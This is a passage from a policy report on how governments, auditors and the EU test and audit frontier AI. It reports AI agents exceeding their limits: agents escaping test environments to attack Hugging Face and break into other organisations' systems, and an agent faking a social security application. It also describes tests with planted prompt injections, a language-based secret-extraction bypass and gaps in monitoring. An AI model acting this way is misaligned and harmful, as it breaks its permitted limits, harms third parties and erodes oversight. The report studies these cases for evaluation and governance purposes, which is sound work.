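In the third exercise, nine members tested agents; the United States did not take part. Singapore led the larger strand, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group of tasks tested for carelessness, for instance by asking the agent to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

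The members tested two models as agents and did not name them. Model A, a closed model, passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%. These rates are well below those for conversation in the second exercise, but they partly measure competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Some tools broke because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

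Small differences between languages mean little. The members ran each task once, and with 156 tasks a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The AI graders added a larger error. One disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%, and the disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually too lenient. If a grader disagreed on 23% of tasks and was too lenient every time, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 69%.

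A few agents also noticed that the tools were fake. In the English tests, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent invented a person and applied for a US social security number in that person's name while describing the task as an exercise. It is hard to know whether such an agent would have refused if it had believed the request was real.

In the other strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave hacking tasks to two open-weight models and varied one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. That result is no longer a good general guide to setting limits, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens nine months later. A more lasting finding is that the models had run into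 bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so a government needs to check that a task was possible before reporting that a model can't do it.

The full network had published no further exercise by October 2026. Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on 12 routine tasks such as setting up a new employee.

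### What the members have agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It builds on an American government guide and is meant for voluntary use by outside evaluators.

Much of the advice addresses problems that came up in the joint exercises. Evaluators who compare models should always score answers in the same way, but may give different models different instructions if they want to see the best each can do. They should check AI graders against human ones on a sample of answers. They should keep full logs, and record the model version and whether its safeguards were on. They should also use only some of their questions, perhaps 70 to 80%, to improve their instructions, and keep the rest for the final result. Otherwise the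 instructions may work only on those particular questions, and the results may overstate what the model can do in general.

The guide advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a model can perform badly when the evaluator has set it up wrongly. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but a state that adjusts its set-up until it reproduces the developer's score can't then present the match as independent confirmation.

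The guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do, using existing questions and automatic grading. The members left out most of the harder subjects, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, human trials, and how to build new tests or interpret results. They left most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. The guide therefore offers some help with capability claims but very little with absence, conduct or effect claims. The members also left open what evaluators with little money should do first, and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

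UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) collects answers that some members have since proposed. France's institute suggests first asking which decision the results could change, and starting with light tests. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that would help someone build a weapon or get round safeguards. The network plans to work on agents next.

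### What a small state gains, and what it contributes

Pooling gave every member more test material, languages and staff than it had on its own. The report on the third exercise lists 70 contributors, four of them from Kenya. Pooling also gave members a second reading of the same transcripts, which is how Singapore found its error in the pilot.

The joint tests did not give every member a turn at running the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each member did in each exercise. Singapore and Britain each led part of all three exercises and ran models every time. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, translated and graded the Kiswahili version, and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and there is no record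 of Kenya running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income can't fully explain who ran models. Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles, or the reports may have left out some of their work.

Kenya is still better placed than a government that receives only a summary, because Kenyan staff have read what the agents did. But they have to trust that Singapore ran the tests as described, and they used a scoring system that other members designed and that worked poorly in Kiswahili. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tests. Direct access would help most with verification, because Kenya could then repeat Singapore's runs.

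States with even less capacity can find failures that larger ones would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that the agency, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran for more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries. They tried to extract secrets from simulated AI apps in English and their own languages. The partner institutions included a ministry in Laos, a technology academy in Cambodia and a university in Myanmar. China, which is not in the ten-member network, took part through the organisation Concordia AI.

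One participant needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to extract the secret from an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single case, and someone who had already beaten the app in English would have known what to look for. But finding the flaw took only a Khmer speaker and access to the app, and an English-speaking laboratory would probably have missed it, however much computing power it had. A state like Cambodia can use this method to quickly disprove a claim that an app is safe in Khmer, but not to confirm one.

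Pooling has not given members access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used only models anyone could download, and the third added closed models, with no sign that they were early versions. Britain has early access through its own agreements with developers, and sharing the results more widely could put that access at risk. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew other governments would see the results. Governments may also want to keep findings about hacking to themselves.

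### Open-weight models as a substitute

A state that can't get an unreleased closed model can download an open-weight one and test it on its own machines. It can repeat any part of the test as often as it likes. The developer can't withdraw the model, change it between runs or see the test questions. Two governments can confirm that they have the same model by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. They also have full white-box access, meaning they can inspect the model's weights and internal computations.

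The best open models are close enough to the frontier to make this worthwhile. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), UK AISI estimated that they trail by four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the institute's cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

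A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because progress at the frontier is uneven. The institute had seen some of the biggest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. British and American testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The four-to-seven-month estimate covers only hacking, so the gap in other areas, such as biology, could be different.

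An open model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence about a closed model than its failure is. Suppose a developer claims that its new closed model can't break into a certain kind of network, and a state finds that GLM-5.2 can. The claim then looks doubtful, since the newer closed models are generally better at hacking, and the state has good grounds to ask for a direct test. If GLM-5.2 fails, the state has learned almost nothing about the closed model, which may be much better at hacking.

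A model's tendencies are even harder to infer from another company's model than its abilities are. Whether a model has a hidden objective, or behaves differently when it notices a test, depends on how its developer trained it. Testing an open model also cannot show whether a closed model's filters work or whether the closed model's developer monitors its agents.

Open models are more useful for practice. A government that may get only a few days with a closed model can use an open one to find broken tools, bad translations and lenient graders beforehand. It should still expect some new problems, because a stronger model may detect a fake tool that a weaker one did not.

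### Proposals for a shared institute

Some researchers and officials want governments to go beyond occasional joint exercises. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a secretariat for the network, joint funding and several tiers of membership, and mentioned regional institutes so that each country would not have to set up its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues want international bodies to fund permanent testing institutions in Africa with their own computing power. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a more ambitious idea from a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026. Speakers there called for a coalition of middle powers (countries with some influence, but far less than the United States or China) that would have authority over AI companies.

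Together, these suggest a possible design for a shared test facility, though none of them is a worked-out plan. Several governments would pay for one permanent staff, one set of secret tests and enough computers to run open models, and would negotiate with developers as a group.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer if the facility only tests models. Running a test costs much less than developing it, and ten governments that share a test pay to develop it only once. Training its own frontier models would cost a coalition far more. One adviser in Ottawa said that Canada lacked the chips to be taken seriously if it called for a pause in AI development.

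Secrecy is a harder problem, because test questions or a developer's secrets could leak from each additional member. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest that governments might share methods for national-security tests only with countries with which they already share intelligence, and give other countries a lower tier of membership. But Kenya would then be excluded from the tests it is least able to build, and would have to trust the inner group's results. Encrypted hardware, which Singapore has tried with a Google model, might reduce the problem by letting members run a test without seeing all of it.

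A shared institute would also invite free riding. Countries that had paid nothing could still use its published warnings about models, so each government would be tempted to let the others pay. The institute could share its results only with members, but then outsiders would have less reason to believe them. Letting members contribute work instead of money might partly solve this. In the joint exercises, for example, nobody else in the network was likely to grade the Kiswahili answers if Kenya didn't.

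A coalition can do less about the home state's veto than about the other objections. A large group of countries could threaten to keep a developer out of a much bigger market than Britain's, which might well persuade the company. But the threat would not bind the US government, which had issued its export-control order to Anthropic the week before the Ottawa meeting. One speaker in Ottawa reported that many people at American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. Even if that is true, those employees could not lawfully hand over a model that the US government had ordered their company to keep.

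That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. A veto might be less likely under US leadership, but the other members would still get new models only when Washington was willing to share them.

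## Private auditors inside American AI companies

Governments learn little from joint tests about what a developer does inside its own offices. A few private organisations began to gain access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR access to its internal systems. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI uses the term "embedded assessors" for people who work on the company's premises and equipment but are employed by another organisation. Most governments can only read what these assessors publish.

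Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outside tests of a finished model miss serious risks. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose during development, and a test of the final version would have come too late to catch it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument also fits the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, which was an internal model.

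### What METR gets at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the METR team now has "employee-like access", which Anthropic describes as close to what its own risk assessment team has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also supplied equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

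METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much that exception covers. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

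METR had worked under weaker terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the new arrangement, on terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the published version of the review with deep access left out most of its best evidence. Auditors who see more will also see more secrets, so a government can't infer from "employee-like access" how much the published report will contain.

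Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it will evaluate a company that is both its client and its supplier.

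### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* give less access than that and assign each organisation its own task.

Apollo has the widest brief. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will check four claims, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Most of these are claims that something is absent. To check them, Apollo will get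 unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

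*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in detail the terms for the fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It also decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

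OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model repeatedly broke into government websites, the affected governments might not find out, although the committee would.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

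Some safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters because an employee who knows about a hidden problem may not want the company to know who raised it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

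### The White House deadline

The US government now more or less expects AI companies to use outside auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

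Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. The commitments are also voluntary, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November pilots as a way of meeting them. If a narrow six-week project is enough to meet the commitments, a foreign government learns very little from knowing that a company has an auditor unless it also knows the terms of the audit.

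### What auditors have found from the inside

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers with deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Nobody could have found these gaps by questioning a released model. In a similar check of conduct claims at Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

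An auditor can also compare what a company writes in private with what it publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

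In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of a model automating AI research. Using non-public material, METR found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. A government that had read only the original public version could not have told that the argument was weak.

### Four levels of audit

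How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditors could examine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which a government can use to ask about this. The table shows what each level requires, what it could detect and roughly what it would cost. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
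|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; a released model that differs from the audited one | $1 million or more |
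| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to every model, training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, dismantling of sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

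Brundage and colleagues judged that the best auditing practice at the time met AAL-1. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic had shared an unredacted draft, among the first audits to reach that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading ones.

The autumn arrangements don't fit neatly into one level. METR's access at Anthropic seems to meet much of AAL-2 and, in places, to go further. But AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company provide the funding, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. Transluce will see internal models and test transcripts, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but six weeks is too short for AAL-2. A company could truthfully advertise the deepest access in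 any of its agreements even if the audit as a whole met only a lower level.

The scale also involves a conflict of interest. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose, helped write the paper. They know the work better than almost anyone and were candid about what the lower levels miss, but they gain if governments demand more audits. A government adopting the scale might therefore want someone else to decide which level an audit has reached.

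### Checking a company against its own rules

A narrower kind of audit checks only whether a company does what it promised. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company complies with its framework. It divides the design of such a review into six questions: who conducts it, which sources they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect the company's decisions, and when the review takes place. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer.

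A reviewer who reports before a launch can stop a company from skipping a required test, but may have to work in a hurry. Reporting a year later lets the reviewer examine what happened, though by then people have been using the model for months. A foreign government should care most about which sources the reviewer uses and what the reviewer discloses. A reviewer who reads only the company's documents can confirm only that the documents are in order, and a published verdict of "compliant" means little if readers can't see which promises the reviewer checked.

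Homewood and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks for the company, including security risks, extra expense and possible damage to its reputation. The company also writes the framework, so one that promised very little can comply fully and still be dangerous. Compliance reviews do have one advantage for a distant state, because whether staff ran a promised test before launch has a definite answer, whereas experts disagree on the judgments needed to decide whether a model is safe.

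### What a distant reader has to trust

Suppose officials in Nairobi read a published audit that concludes that an American developer monitors its agents properly. They have not seen the logs or spoken to the auditors, so they have to trust five things before they can rely on the conclusion.

A state that relies on private auditors needs to believe that they are competent. METR has repeatedly found problems, so it must have some skill at looking for them. A report of no problems is harder to interpret, and no accreditation scheme exists to separate a careful search from a poor one. Kenya could test auditors itself by planting a fault in an open-weight model, asking several firms to examine it, and seeing which of them find the fault.

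METR's independence is more contested. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection seems the strongest, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails on the same point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it, though softened wording would be as hard to detect here as at Britain's institute.

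The officials also depend on the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's best-known system is well controlled but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. METR's reinforcement-learning assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers one training run. A good result would be little evidence about the company's other runs, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily miss this limit.

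Auditors may also not be free to publish everything they see, so it helps when they state what was redacted. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. The November assessment of Anthropic told readers that most of the best evidence was missing, and they have to take METR's interpretation of that evidence on trust. That is a lot to ask, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

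Finally, the arrangement works only if the US government tolerates it. In September 2026, the government asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. It could presumably also ask them to withhold an audit from foreign readers, and officials in Nairobi might not find out that it had done so.

If the officials are 90% confident in each of the five things, and the possible failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance falls to 50% if the failures never coincide and rises to 90% if they always do. It is probably somewhat above 59%, because a company that put pressure on its auditors would be likely to affect their independence, scope and publications together. Even if Kenya removed all doubt about one of the five, the chance would rise only to 0.9^4, or about 66%, assuming independent failures.

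### Could the state commission the auditor?

The most obvious remedy is for the state to choose and pay the auditor itself. The cost is manageable. Ten governments sharing an AAL-2 audit of about $1 million would each pay about $100,000. They could choose the questions, and the auditor would no longer depend on the developer for its fee. Anthropic has said it would prefer audits to be paid for with government or pooled money rather than its own.

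But the auditor would still need the developer to grant it access. The European Union has the legal power to appoint independent experts, while a smaller state's leverage is mostly its purchasing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A developer may not open its training records to win one small country's hospital contract, but it might if ten countries negotiated together. It would probably be easier to pay an organisation that already has access to answer a few more questions, but the state would then be bound by the access terms that organisation negotiated with the developer.

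### Could it send its own staff?

A government would have less need to trust the auditors' competence or independence if one of its own officials observed the audit. The official could explain afterwards how the auditors reached their conclusion, even if they weren't allowed to repeat the details. One person couldn't examine a whole company, but could notice if the auditors never asked an obvious question.

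The difficulty is gaining access. OpenAI screens each of Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and would surely look harder at an employee of a foreign government. The US government might also object, since it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June. The state could lend an official to an auditing organisation for a year, to work under that organisation's contract and security rules. That might reassure the company, but the US government might still object because the official would be a foreign national.

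### Could it read the unredacted report?

Giving a few governments the full report would directly address the problem of redaction. OpenAI already accepts that its board committee should see Transluce's complete findings, and Brundage and colleagues support sharing full reports with regulators in some cases. Anthropic said it redacted material to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern applies less to a state with no frontier developer of its own than to, say, China.

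A ministry that holds a copy of an unredacted audit could leak it, and so could any hacker who got into the ministry's systems. Attackers already target auditors. In March 2026 they stole a digital key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). Giving copies to twenty ministries would give attackers many more chances. It would be safer to let officials read the report at the company or the auditor's office without taking a copy.

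However, access to the full text doesn't make up for an audit's narrow scope. Even the unredacted version covers only what the auditors saw, so it omits any system they never learned about.

### Should auditors bear liability?

A state could also demand that auditors pay for harm caused by a careless report. The risk of paying damages would give a firm reason to investigate more thoroughly and to resist a client who wants gentler wording, but also to add so many qualifications that nobody can rely on its report. Small nonprofits might leave the field to large consulting firms, which can better afford insurance but are more likely to do other business with the developers. Brundage and colleagues want to protect good-faith auditors from some legal risks if they follow established best practice.

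For a state like Kenya, the practical obstacles are larger. It would have to persuade a court that an American auditor owed a duty to a foreign government that had never hired it, and then prove carelessness when the evidence might be in the redacted pages. If an AI system had caused a disaster, no nonprofit could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage. A government could penalize the auditor more cheaply by refusing to accept its future reports. If several governments did this together, developers would have much less reason to hire that auditor.

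## The European Union's legal power to demand access

A private auditor sees only what a company has agreed to show. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand much more from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and to fine those that refuse. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. The powers won't cover models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

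### The powers, article by article

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

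Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so only if the information it got under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk" at EU level. The Act uses that term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An investigation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, and can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

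Under Article 93, the Commission may require a company to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the article sets only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on these models, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the company before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

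The Act is vague about what "access" means, but the Commission spelled it out in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to change the system's state during a test, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. That would keep test questions secret, but it could also leave the Commission's testers as the only people watching a dangerous model, and the British institute's accident in July showed how badly an unwatched test can go. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

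On paper, these powers are at least as strong as any in the private agreements of autumn 2026, and a developer can't end them when it dislikes a finding. But the Act does not require companies to wait for the Commission's approval before launching a model. Britain, which has no legal right to access, may therefore see a new model before the EU does.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets out a method. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

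Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, including a variant with the fewest safeguards.

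The exceptions are reasonable, but both depend heavily on the developer's judgment. The developer decides whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one and whether any of the applicants was good enough. It also chooses its evaluators, whereas the Commission chooses them under Article 92. The Code therefore gives the Commission more evidence, but that evidence has most of the weaknesses of a private audit.

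Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the Code's signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. The Commission says on its enforcement powers page that "most of the relevant providers" have signed. Signing can help a developer slightly, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

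### Forty people and €9 million

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers took effect. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These staff have to cover every developer of advanced models that sells in the EU, and every kind of danger from biological weapons to manipulation.

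In 2025 the Commission put out a €9.08 million tender for extra help, split into six contracts, five on particular kinds of risk and one on software for testing agents. At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, the whole sum would pay for about ten private audits at AAL-2, the level at which auditors begin to sample a company's logs. That might be enough for a few serious investigations, but not for regular checks on every frontier model.

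The Commission's rules on independence also make it harder to hire the most experienced experts. When it appoints an expert, it must take into account any contracts the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule doesn't bar them, but the Commission has most reason to question the independence of the organisations with the most experience inside these companies. Most members of the Scientific Panel work in academia, so they are more likely to be independent, but they have probably seen less of how frontier developers run their tests.

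### The first inquiries

The Commission began by requesting information from some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in September 2026 but did not name the developers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission had not written to every company because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

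On 14 October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations during testing. The AI Office sent its requests because it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said that the first requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

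A government can't answer these questions about conduct by testing a released model. Australia had to rely on what OpenAI chose to put in an email about the Medicare breach, whereas the Commission could reject the first set of documents as inadequate and require better ones.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any tests of either company's models under Article 92.

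### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. An unreleased model that escapes from a test seems to fit that description well. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research.

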